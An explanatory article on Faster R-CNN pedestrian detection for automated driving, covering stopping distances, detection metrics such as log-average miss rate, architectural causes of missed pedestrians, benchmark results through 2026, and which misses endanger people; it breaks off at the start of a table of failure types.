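# Pedestrian detection with Faster R-CNN in automated driving: missed detections, new conditions and harm

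## What a pedestrian detector does in a vehicle and how it is scored

A pedestrian detector is software that finds the people in an image and marks where each one is. In automated driving, the images come from cameras on the vehicle many times a second, and the vehicle uses the results to decide whether to brake or steer. Since the mid-2010s, nearly all detectors have been neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings. Engineers train a network by running it on images in which people have already marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the settings to reduce the network's errors.

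Shaoqing Ren and colleagues published Faster R-CNN, one of these networks, in 2015 as a detector for objects of any kind. Its first stage suggests regions that may hold an object, and its second stage classifies them. Researchers soon retrained it on pedestrians. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) called it the de-facto standard among detector architectures. They also introduced a dataset of the same name, which has 5,000 street scenes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with about 35,000 people marked.

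### From camera frame to brakes

*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of General Motors' approach, describes the classical self-driving system as a chain of separate programs that engineers can inspect and test individually. The programs handle perception, prediction, motion planning and control.

Suppose a man steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The camera captures a frame, a grid of coloured pixels, and the detector turns it into a short list of detections. Each detection has the corners of a bounding box (a rectangle around a supposed person), a class label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. If no box for the man remains, the later programs receive no information about him from this frame.

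The tracker then links boxes from successive frames into one moving person and calculates their speed and direction. Trackers commonly wait for a few detections in a row before starting a track, so that one spurious box doesn't trigger hard braking, and they keep an existing track through a few frames without detections. A single miss therefore has little effect once a track exists, but a run of misses at the start delays all the later steps. A prediction program uses the track to estimate where the man will be over the next few seconds, the planner chooses a path and speed that avoid him, and the controller converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

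A box in an image gives a pedestrian's direction but not their distance. Software can estimate the distance from the person's apparent height. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall who is Z metres away appears 1,750/Z pixels tall, or about 58 pixels at 30 m. If the box is a tenth too short at that distance, the estimate is more than 3 m too far. The estimate can also be wrong for a child, who looks like a more distant adult.

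Other sensors help here. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures both distance and speed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar in its robotaxis supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras supply the details needed to interpret the scene, such as signs and the colour of a traffic light, and radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Tests on recorded data partly support this. *DinoRADE* (2026), a paper on combining radar with cameras, reports that methods relying on camera and lidar lost much of their accuracy in bad weather, while radar alone stayed fairly steady. Radar-based methods even scored slightly better in bad weather than in good. The paper attributes this to where the labelled objects were in each set of recordings, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate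 the effect of weather.

How early the first box must arrive is a matter of physics. During the reaction time t, which runs from the light entering the camera to the brakes taking hold, the vehicle keeps its speed v and covers v·t. It then slows at a deceleration a and needs a further v²/(2a) to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a vehicle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 6.9 m before braking and 13.8 m while braking, about 21 m in all. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the distances are 11.1 m and 35.3 m, about 46 m in all. The 60 percent increase in speed more than doubles the total distance because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the totals become 26 m and 60 m.

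The same formula gives the effect of a late detection on impact speed. If the detector misses a person for half a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels another 6.9 m before it reacts. If the person is 21 m ahead, a vehicle that would have stopped just short of them instead hits them at about 35 km/h.

### Faster R-CNN and the vehicles of 2026

Researchers now use Faster R-CNN mostly as a baseline. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three came from the YOLO family, which skips the proposal stage to save time. One was DETR, built on the transformer architecture that also underlies language models. The fifth, Faster R-CNN, represented the two-stage detectors. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for missing people from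 the air, compares the Faster R-CNN from torchvision, a free software library, with newer YOLO and transformer models. Faster R-CNN is a convenient baseline because anyone can download it and compare new results with a decade of published ones.

Developers describe their own vehicles differently. Waymo says that the industry began with specialised modules, including one for pedestrian detection, and that it has since moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current layout. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects together with embeddings, learned lists of numbers that carry more detail than a box can. A second, slower network interprets unusual scenes. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path, and a separate validation layer checks that path before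 the vehicle follows it.

Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Ashok Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes one model that takes in camera video, maps and the car's own motion and produces the next steering and acceleration command. The model can also output detected vehicles, road boundaries and similar information, which engineers use for debugging. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated web page, describes 48 networks, some of which detect objects in each camera's images separately; it probably reflects an older design. Tesla uses the single-network approach in driverless robotaxis and in a driver-assistance product. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver-assistance product needs a person's active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

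Other companies use designs that fall between these two. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, across products from driver assistance to driverless cars. At General Motors, Agarwal describes a shared network that sends both embeddings and readable outputs, such as tracks of other road users, to the program that generates the path. The companies disagree about which design is safer. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems, which go straight from sensor data to steering, could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Elluswamy argues against modules because information is lost at each boundary between them.

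None of these descriptions mentions Faster R-CNN, so its error rates are not those of a robotaxi. The method of checking for errors applies better to robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that when a system lists the objects around it, engineers can compare the list with what was really there. This comparison is less informative for a single-network design, because the car may slow for a person who never appears in the debugging output, or fail to slow for one who does.

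Many ordinary cars use pedestrian detection for a more modest purpose, automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes if the driver doesn't. A US rule would require new cars to have it, including for pedestrians, from September 2029. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the road-safety regulator NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to delay this until September 2031, and that its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The pedestrian tests go up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and a car at that speed needs 39 m to stop with the reaction time and dry-road braking assumed above.

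### Matches, misses and false alarms

Researchers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws with the boxes annotators have already made for each person in the same images. In the CityPersons dataset, the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the point midway between the feet, and software adds a box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. The box covers the whole body even when a parked car hides the legs.

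The detector's box and the annotator's rarely coincide exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used the customary threshold of 0.5 on four benchmarks in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* If the annotated box is 41 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, they share 31 × 100 = 3,100 square pixels and together cover 5,100. The IoU is 0.61, so the boxes match. At 14 pixels to the right, about a third of the box's width, the IoU falls to 0.49 and they no longer match. Pedestrians' boxes are narrow, so a small sideways error can lose a match.

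An example scene has four pedestrians: a man crossing, a woman on the kerb, a child beside a parked car, and a second woman far down the road. The detector outputs six boxes, listed from most to least confident. The last two columns give recall and precision when the threshold is set just below each box's score.

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | IoU | Result | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
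| 0.98 | Man crossing | 0.84 | Match | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| 0.91 | Woman on the kerb | 0.78 | Match | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 0.75 | Litter bin | 0 | False alarm | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | Child | 0.61 | Match | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.52 | Man crossing, a second time | 0.55 | False alarm | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.20 | Woman far down the road | 0.57 | Match | 4/4 | 4/6 |

If no box above the threshold matches a person, that person counts as a miss, or false negative. A box that matches nobody is a false alarm, or false positive. Each person can match only one box, so the duplicate box around the man is also a false alarm. Recall is the share of the people present who are detected, and precision is the share of boxes that match a person. A threshold of 0.5 removes the distant woman's box, leaving three matches, two false alarms and one miss, so recall is 75 percent and precision is 60 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes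 both false alarms but also the child's box.

Choosing that threshold requires a judgement about which error is worse. *AegisBench* sets it once for each model and dataset, at the value that gives the highest F1 score on clean images, and keeps it for all 28 test conditions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It gives equal weight to false alarms and misses, which is questionable when the missed pedestrian is a child.

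Average precision (AP) covers every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. In its simplest form, it is the average of the precision at each row where recall goes up, here (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67)/4 = 0.85. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the curve. AP measures how well the detector ranks people above litter bins. It includes the distant woman, even though a vehicle running at a threshold of 0.5 would discard her box and so miss one of the four people, despite the AP of 0.85.

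Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several object classes, and mAP50 is mAP with a match defined as an IoU of at least 0.5. Mahin and colleagues report mAP50 over cars, buses, trucks and people, as well as results for each class. The separate figures matter because AP for people can fall by 20 points while the mean over the four classes falls by only 5.

### The log-average miss rate and the "reasonable" pedestrian

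Pedestrian benchmarks mostly use another score. The miss rate is 1 minus recall, and researchers plot it against the number of false alarms per image, pooled over the whole test set, as the threshold varies. They read off the miss rate m at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image: 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the nine values:

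log-average miss rate = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉)^(1/9)

A lower score is better. If the miss rate falls in equal proportional steps from 40 percent at the strictest of the nine points to 10 percent at the loosest, the score is 20 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 22 percent. Because the score is a geometric mean, halving the miss rate at any one point lowers the score by about 7 percent of its value, whether the miss rate there falls from 40 to 20 percent or from 10 to 5.

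The range has little to do with what driving requires. At ten frames a second, a detector would produce one false alarm every ten seconds at the strict end and ten every second at the loose end. Passengers would not tolerate braking at either rate, so trackers and other sensors have to filter out most of the false alarms. In the 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues also reported a variant of the score for one corrected version of the Caltech benchmark, an older collection of driving video. Its range starts at 0.0001 false alarms per image, or one in about 17 minutes at the same frame rate.

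When *CityPersons* appeared, the best published score on Caltech's original annotations was 9.6 percent. Like the scores researchers normally quote, it covers only the "reasonable" subset, which is people at least 50 pixels tall with at most 35 percent of the body hidden. It therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed about one in ten of all pedestrians, even averaged over thresholds.

The distance at which a person appears 50 pixels tall depends on the camera. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, it is 35 m for someone 1.75 m tall. A vehicle doing 80 km/h needs 46 m to stop, and at that distance the same person is 38 pixels tall, too small for the "reasonable" subset. A higher-resolution camera increases the distance at which a person appears 50 pixels tall, and CityPersons images have about seven times as many pixels as Caltech's. The subset's limit on how much of the body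 can be hidden excludes people at every distance. Zhang and colleagues grouped the pedestrians in CityPersons by which part of the body was covered, and the two groups that roughly correspond to the "reasonable" subset made up 55.9 percent of them.

The benchmark also excludes some parts of the image from scoring. Annotators mark "ignore regions" where they can't tell whether a person is present, where a crowd is too dense to separate, or where the human figure is a poster, a statue or a reflection. CityPersons has about 13,000 of these. Detections there don't affect the score, which is reasonable when the correct label is unclear or the figure isn't a real person. But the standard evaluation also ignores people sitting down, people in unusual postures and people riding bicycles or motorcycles. Riders are about a tenth of everyone annotated in the dataset, and a detector could miss all of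 them without any change in its score.

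## How Faster R-CNN finds pedestrians and where it can lose them

The first stage of Faster R-CNN is a region proposal network (RPN), which passes a few hundred rectangles to a second network that classifies them and corrects their edges. Girshick (2015) introduced the second network in *Fast R-CNN*, where the rectangles came from a separate program. That program became the slow part, as Selective Search, a common choice, took about 1.5 seconds per image. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) replaced the separate program with the RPN, which reuses the second network's computations and adds only 10 milliseconds. Their complete detector took 198 milliseconds per image on their graphics processor, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time.

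Faster R-CNN can lose a pedestrian at any step between the camera image and the final list of boxes, and in a different way at each one.

### The feature map

Ren and colleagues built the more accurate version of Faster R-CNN on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. Each of its thirteen convolutional layers slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each location matches each filter's pattern. Early filters respond to edges, later ones to larger structures such as limbs or wheels. The network halves the width and height of the grid of responses at four points by keeping only each filter's strongest response in each 2 by 2 block. In the resulting feature map, neighbouring cells are 16 image pixels apart (the feature stride), and each cell holds 512 numbers.

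Pedestrians who appear small in an image lose detail before the network scores anything, because the software by default rescales each image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. CityPersons images are 1,024 pixels high, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall would shrink to 29 pixels tall and 12 wide, which is narrower than one cell of the feature map.

Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) note in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that Faster R-CNN takes its features from the last layer whatever the size of the object, so the image area that a feature depends on can be much larger than the object, or smaller. With VGG-16, the RPN's output at each position depends on an area of about 228 by 228 pixels. A pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 40 wide fills about 6 percent of that area.

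### Anchors and the region proposal network

At every cell, the RPN starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes centred on that cell. They come in three sizes, with areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, and three shapes: square, twice as tall as wide, and twice as wide as tall. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 of them. For each anchor, the RPN outputs a score for the presence of an object and four numbers that move and resize the anchor to fit it. If the anchor has centre (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ, and the fitted box has centre (x, y), width w and height h, the four numbers are:

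tₓ = (x − xₐ)/wₐ, t_y = (y − yₐ)/hₐ, t_w = log(w/wₐ), t_h = log(h/hₐ)

Among the smallest anchors, the one closest in shape to the pedestrian of 80 by 40 pixels is 181 pixels tall and 91 wide. To fit this anchor to the person, the network must output log(80/181) = −0.82 for the height and the same value for the width, which shrinks both to less than half.

Training makes small pedestrians harder to detect. An anchor counts as positive if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, and as negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors in between have no effect. The example pedestrian fits entirely inside the 181-by-91 anchor but covers only a fifth of it, so the IoU is 0.20. Under these two rules alone, every anchor over this person would be negative, and the network would learn to reject them. An extra rule prevents this by making the anchor with the highest IoU positive,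 however low that IoU is. Ren and colleagues included it for "some rare cases", but with their default anchors, distant pedestrians routinely need it. A person whose box is twice as tall as it is wide must be about 150 pixels tall to exceed 0.7 with the smallest anchor. In an unscaled image from the camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length, the person would have to be within about 12 m.

An anchor of the right size can still be in the wrong place. Anchors are 16 pixels apart, so the nearest one may be 8 pixels to the side of a pedestrian. For a person 40 pixels tall and 16 wide, an anchor of exactly the same size would then have an IoU of only a third. A small pedestrian's score can also change from frame to frame as they move across the grid, which may delay a tracker that waits for several detections in a row.

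The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, has one part for the score and one for the box:

L = (1/256) Σ C(pᵢ, yᵢ) + (10/2400) Σ yᵢ R(tᵢ − gᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. C is −log pᵢ for a positive anchor and −log(1 − pᵢ) for a negative one, so a positive anchor adds 0.1 to the first sum if its probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if its probability is 0.1. In the second sum, tᵢ holds the four predicted adjustments and gᵢ the correct ones. R adds up a penalty for each difference e between them. The penalty is e²/2 when |e| < 1 and |e| − 1/2 otherwise. The factor yᵢ removes this penalty for negative anchors, which have no correct box. The weights 1/256 and 10/2400 are nearly equal, so the two sums count about equally.

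For each image, the training software samples 256 anchors, at most half of them positive, and fills the rest with negatives. In a street scene with one pedestrian, nearly the whole sample is background. The loss has no term for danger, so an anchor on a child in the vehicle's path has the same weight as one on someone at a distant bus stop.

### From 20,000 anchors to 300 proposals

Many of the adjusted boxes surround the same object, so the software removes overlapping ones with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it is above a threshold, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. A threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals per image. The software passes only the highest-scoring ones, typically 300, to the second stage. If 300 other proposals score higher than the one around a pedestrian, the second stage never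 receives that proposal.

Ren and colleagues measured how much the ranking matters on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes of everyday objects. A fixed second stage reached an mAP of 55.1 percent with the 100 highest-ranked proposals, but only 44.6 percent with 100 proposals drawn at random. At 1,000 proposals, the random draw did about as well as the ranking (55.8 against 56.3 percent), so the ranking matters most when few proposals are kept.

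The RPN rarely misses pedestrians if its anchors suit their size and shape. In their 2016 tests on Caltech, Zhang and colleagues gave every anchor the shape of the average pedestrian, with a width 0.41 times the height, and used nine heights starting at 40 pixels, each 1.3 times the last. With 100 proposals per image, the RPN found more than 95 percent of the people at an IoU of 0.7. However, Caltech images contain only one or two people on average. Some CityPersons images show about 100, so a limit of 100 proposals would leave one for each person and none for anything else.

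### Pooling a small person into a 7-by-7 grid

The second network takes an input of fixed size, but proposals vary in size. Girshick's solution is region-of-interest (RoI) pooling. The software lays each proposal over the feature map, divides the proposal into 7 by 7 bins, and keeps the largest value of each feature in each bin.

This works well for large objects. A proposal of 224 by 224 pixels covers 14 by 14 cells at stride 16, so each bin summarises four cells. The pedestrian of 80 by 40 pixels covers only 5 by 2.5 cells. The software works in whole cells, so it has 10 to 15 cells to fill 49 bins, and it copies each cell into three to five bins. The resulting grid has as many bins as a large object's but holds far less information. Zhang and colleagues describe the features as "flat" and hard to tell apart.

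Rounding to whole cells also moves the edges of the region by up to 8 pixels, a fifth of this person's width. A pedestrian would have to be 112 pixels wide, and so about 270 tall, to span one cell per bin across their width. With the 1,000-pixel focal length, only adults within about 6.5 m appear that large. The RPN avoids this problem because it scores fixed-size windows on the feature map without pooling.

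### The second classifier and the removal of overlapping boxes

Two further layers process the pooled grid and output a probability for each object class and for "background", along with a second set of box adjustments. The probability for "person" becomes the confidence score, and the detector misses a pedestrian if it discards their box for scoring below the threshold. Benchmark miss rates leave out much of this loss because researchers keep very weak detections when they compute them. For example, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.01 in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*.

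The loss for this stage has the same two parts as the RPN's, but the training examples are chosen differently. Girshick drew a quarter of them from proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. The rest served as background and had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, so they were mostly badly placed boxes around real objects. A tree trunk with nobody near it has an IoU of 0 with every person, so under this rule it never appears as a background example. If the classifier then gives tree trunks high scores, a threshold high enough to exclude them also removes real pedestrians.

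A final round of non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes, but it can also remove a box around a different person. Suppose two adults at nearly the same distance each have a box 100 pixels tall and 41 wide. If one box is shifted x pixels sideways from the other, their IoU is (41 − x)/(41 + x). With a threshold of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box when x is below about 14 pixels, or 24 cm in the street. With a threshold of 0.3, which is also common, the limit is about 22 pixels, or 38 cm.

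A child in front of a parent is a harder case. If the child is 60 percent as tall, their box has 36 percent of the area of the adult's and can lie entirely inside it, giving an IoU of 0.36. Non-maximum suppression keeps both boxes at a threshold of 0.5 but only one at 0.3. While the two stay together, the remaining box still shows that someone is there. If the child runs ahead, the tracker may have no history of the child as a separate person.

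Raising the overlap threshold for suppression keeps more boxes around neighbouring pedestrians but also more duplicates. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (Lu and Ma, 2019) describes two compromises. Soft suppression lowers the scores of overlapping boxes without deleting them, and adaptive suppression allows more overlap where people stand close together.

Their own approach uses the head, which is usually the last part of a person to disappear behind someone else. They trained separate Faster R-CNN detectors on single body parts of equal area. Among CityPersons pedestrians with between 35 and 80 percent of the body hidden, the head-and-shoulders detector had a log-average miss rate of 56.5 percent and the lower-body detector 82.8 percent. Heads are clearly the better cue, but a miss rate above 50 percent is still poor.

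### Why the second stage made detection worse in 2016

Two groups, each with a first author named Zhang, measured how these weaknesses affect detection on Caltech. The group that published in 2016 first found that its RPN, used alone as a pedestrian detector, had a log-average miss rate of 14.9 percent. Adding the second stage, which is meant to improve the RPN's output, raised the miss rate to 20.2 percent.

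They suspected coarse features and a lack of difficult background examples, and tested both by changing the second stage while keeping the proposals the same:

| Second stage | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| None (RPN alone) | 14.9% |
| Original, stride 16 | 20.2% |
| Original, stride 8 | 16.2% |
| Original, stride 8, with hard negative mining | 14.3% |
| Boosted forest, stride 8, with hard negative mining | 13.7% |
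| Separate network applied to the image pixels | 13.1% |
| Boosted forest on two finer layers, with hard negative mining | 9.6% |

Halving the stride, by skipping one reduction in the feature map and spreading out the later filters to cover the same area, recovered 4 points. The separate network's results support the same explanation. This network crops each proposal from the original image and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, so it never pools from a coarse map. It improved on the RPN's results, whereas the original second stage had made them worse.

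Hard negative mining, which the paper also calls bootstrapping, means running a partly trained classifier on the training images, collecting the background regions it mistakes for people, and training again with those included. The group did this six times, adding about 5,000 regions each time. This lowered the miss rate further, from 16.2 to 14.3 percent.

A boosted forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained mainly on the errors of the earlier ones. Replacing the neural classifier with a forest gained only 0.6 points when both used the same features and the same mined examples. The forest's main advantage was that it could use features from any layer, while the original classifier needs an input of a fixed form. With features from two earlier layers, both at a stride of 4 pixels, the forest reached 9.6 percent. The earliest layer tested did worse when used alone, at 15.9 percent.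 Its grid is even finer, but its filters respond only to simple patterns, and higher resolution helps only if the features remain informative.

These tests are good evidence that both causes matter and that coarse features do more harm. However, the tests all come from one benchmark, in which most people appear small. The second stage would probably do less harm on a dataset of nearby pedestrians.

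### Five changes in 2017

The group behind *CityPersons* kept both stages. Zhang and colleagues found that the unmodified detector failed mainly on people 50 to 70 pixels tall, who dominate Caltech, and they made five changes one after another:

| Change | Log-average miss rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Faster R-CNN | 20.98% | – |
| Anchor sizes chosen from the data | 18.11% | 2.87 |
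| Input image enlarged to twice the size | 14.37% | 3.74 |
| Different training algorithm (Adam) | 12.70% | 1.67 |
| No training examples from ignore regions | 11.37% | 1.33 |
| Stride reduced from 16 to 8 pixels | 10.27% | 1.10 |

The researchers divided the training pedestrians into ten equal groups by size and used the eleven boundaries as anchor sizes. Most anchors were therefore small, as were most of the pedestrians. The Adam optimizer adjusts how much each of the network's settings changes at each training step. The original software treated ignore regions as background, although some contain crowds of real people, so it trained the network to reject those people. The change to ignore regions corrected this mistake in the training data.

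The small gain from the finer stride is misleading because the group had already enlarged the image. The enlargement turned a pedestrian of 80 by 40 pixels into one of 160 by 80, who covers 10 by 5 cells instead of 5 by 2.5. Halving the stride then doubled the cells in each direction again. If the group had changed the stride first, the gain from the stride would probably have been larger and the gain from the enlargement smaller. The group attributes the gain from the enlargement to a closer match with the photographs on which VGG-16 was first trained, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of covering more cells.

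The 2017 group's final score is within a point of the boosted forest's 9.6 percent, without hard negative mining. A second stage therefore doesn't have to harm pedestrian detection, and better resolution and better-fitting anchors can recover most of the loss. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the 2017 group trained on improved annotations.

Enlargement also takes more computation, because doubling an image's sides gives four times as many pixels to process. CityPersons images are already so large that the group could enlarge them only 1.3 times before running out of memory. At that size, the detector had a miss rate of about 13 percent. Using the original images raised the miss rate to about 15 percent but made the detector about twice as fast.

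Most of the remaining errors involved small or hidden people. On Caltech, the adapted detector's miss rate was 52.0 percent for people 30 to 80 pixels tall and 68.3 percent for heavily hidden people. Extra training on CityPersons reduced these rates to 48.5 and 57.7 percent.

On CityPersons itself, the faster version had a miss rate of 25.6 percent for people 50 to 75 pixels tall and between 7 and 8 percent for everyone taller. Feifel and colleagues calculate that someone 1.7 m tall and 22 m away is about 190 pixels tall in these images, so a person of that height who appears 50 to 75 pixels tall is roughly 55 to 85 m away. A car at 50 km/h can stop well within that distance, but one at motorway speed cannot.

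### Feature pyramids, RoIAlign and Cascade R-CNN

Three later inventions addressed the same weaknesses for objects of every kind, and many current versions of Faster R-CNN include the first two.

A feature pyramid gives the detector several feature maps instead of one, usually with strides from 4 to 32 pixels. The network enlarges its coarse late maps and adds them to the finer early ones, so the fine maps also carry information about larger structures. The detector takes the features for small proposals from a fine map. The pedestrian of 80 by 40 pixels covers 20 by 10 cells at stride 4, enough to fill the 7-by-7 grid with distinct values. The boosted forest of 2016 used earlier layers for the same reason, but a pyramid is trained as part of the network and also helps the RPN.

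RoIAlign, introduced in 2017 with the Mask R-CNN network, removes the rounding from pooling, so a proposal 2.5 cells wide keeps that width. It places sampling points at exact positions inside each bin and computes each value as a weighted average of the four nearest cells. This keeps the region in the right place but can't restore detail the feature map has lost, so RoIAlign complements a pyramid.

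Cascade R-CNN, from 2018, deals with imprecise boxes. The original second stage learns to accept any proposal with an IoU of 0.5 or more, so training does little to favor a close fit over a loose one. On Caltech's corrected annotations, the adapted detector of 2017 had a miss rate of 5.8 percent when a match needed an IoU of 0.5, and 30.6 percent when it needed 0.75. Most of the people missed only at the stricter threshold had a box near them that didn't fit well. Cascade R-CNN runs three second stages in a row, passing the corrected boxes from each to the next. Each stage is trained with a stricter IoU threshold than the last, typically 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

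Benchmark results suggest that a cascade helps pedestrian detection. The EuroCity Persons dataset has more than 47,000 images from 31 cities in 12 European countries. The final standings in Eurocity Persons Dataset's *Detection benchmark* include two versions of the SPNet detector. By day, the version with a feature pyramid scored 5.5 percent and the version with a cascade scored 4.2 percent, where lower is better. The cascade version also did better on small and hidden people. The entries are five months apart, so other changes may have contributed.

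Newer components don't guarantee a better detector. In 2019, the dataset's creators tuned a Faster R-CNN as a baseline, and it scored 10.1 percent on daytime images. A year later, another entrant submitted the torchvision version, which normally includes a feature pyramid and RoIAlign, and it did worse, at 14.1 percent. Much of the difference comes from people who appear small in the image, for whom the scores were 19.6 and 29.6 percent. Settings and training can evidently matter as much as architecture, so a weak result for "Faster R-CNN" in a comparison may reflect one team's version more than the method.

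None of the three inventions changes the final step, which suppresses overlapping boxes, so that step can still remove the detection of a person whose box largely coincides with a neighbour's.

### Benchmark leaders in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2016 and 2017 are now out of date. In *Favoring One Among Equals*, Shastry, Teja and colleagues (2024) present one of the strongest recent detectors, a transformer that needs no suppression step. They first asked why transformers had lagged behind convolutional networks in detecting pedestrians. Transformers of this type learn to output one box per person, so training counts one proposal as correct and all others as wrong, even near-copies of the correct one.

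When training counts only one of m similar proposals as correct, it starts to lower their confidence once each exceeds 1/m. With five proposals around a pedestrian, this happens above 0.2. Shastry and colleagues let up to six proposals count as correct for each person. Later layers of the network still learn to reduce duplicates, so the detector doesn't need a fixed overlap rule, which could delete a person standing behind another.

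*Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025) instead uses a single-stage detector from the YOLO family. During training, extra outputs predict a box around the visible part of each person, and the developers remove these outputs before use. The detector scored 7.7 percent on CityPersons, against 9.9 percent for the detector it was built from, and took 0.10 seconds per image.

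The extra outputs explain less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. Adding them cut the miss rate for heavily hidden people from 35.4 to 33.8 percent but left the main score at 9.1 percent. A penalty for overlapping boxes then improved the main score by 0.7 points, and masking groups of people in the training images improved it by another 0.7. Better handling of ignore regions had helped in a similar way in 2017.

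| Benchmark | Faster R-CNN tuned for pedestrians | Lowest recent score | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 12.8% (2017) | 7.7% (2025) | Huang and colleagues |
| Caltech | 5.8% (2017, corrected annotations) | 2.0% (2024) | Shastry and colleagues |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.1% (2019, by day) | 3.7% (2024) | Shastry and colleagues |

The Caltech row depends on which annotations are used. With the original ones, the same adapted Faster R-CNN scored 10.3 percent. On EuroCity, Shastry and colleagues report 4.7 percent for the previous best detector, but the official standings list 4.2 percent for SPNet and 4.4 percent for LSFM, so their figure may come from different test images. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) presents LSFM, which uses no anchors and replaces the feature pyramid with a module that needs less computation.

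All these scores cover the "reasonable" subset. For heavily hidden people on CityPersons, Huang and colleagues report 32.0 percent for their own detector and 27.1 percent for the transformer. The transformer's lead would be expected if suppression had been deleting hidden people, but the two detectors differ in many other ways.

Two papers from autumn 2026 use tests that don't fit in the table. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) names RC-DETR, another transformer, as state of the art on CrowdHuman, with a log-average miss rate of 38.9 percent. CrowdHuman contains crowd scenes with an average of 23 people per image and isn't a driving benchmark.

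*DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a small detector for crowded scenes and reports 52.9 percent recall and 79.7 percent precision on CityPersons, so the detector missed nearly half of the people counted in that test. It is much lighter than the leading detectors. The evaluation also uses a general object-detection protocol without the "reasonable" filter, so the count probably includes many small and hidden people whom the 7.7 percent figure leaves out.

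## Which missed detections put a person in danger

A detector that misses half the people in a street scene doesn't put half of them in danger. Many are on the pavement or far away, and the vehicle would have driven the same way if the detector had found them. A dangerous miss is one that removes or delays a response the vehicle needed to avoid hitting the person or to hit them more slowly. Five conditions have to hold together:

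1. The person is in the vehicle's path, or may enter it before the vehicle has passed.
2. So little time remains that the vehicle must respond soon.
3. The miss lasts long enough to use up the time to spare.
4. No other sensor or earlier track supplies the missing information.
5. A response would still have changed the outcome.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 21 m to stop. If a man is standing in its lane 40 m ahead, the detector can miss him for another 1.4 seconds and the vehicle will still stop in time. If the first detection comes when he is 15 m away, the vehicle hits him at about 32 km/h, and if it comes at 10 m, at about 44 km/h. A first detection at less than 7 m no longer helps, because the vehicle reaches him before the brakes take hold.

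Each missed frame raises the impact speed over a stretch of road as long as the braking distance, v²/(2a). A vehicle still travelling at its original speed v covers that stretch in v/(2a) seconds, which is 1.0 s at 50 km/h and 1.6 s at 80 km/h. At ten frames a second, the outcome in city traffic can therefore depend on about ten frames. There is slightly more margin when the person is walking across the road, because a vehicle that slows down early may arrive after they have left its path.

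Several other failures can also end in a collision, and benchmarks score them very differently:

| Failure | What happens | Usual benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | The first box appears some time after the person became visible | Misses at first, then matches |
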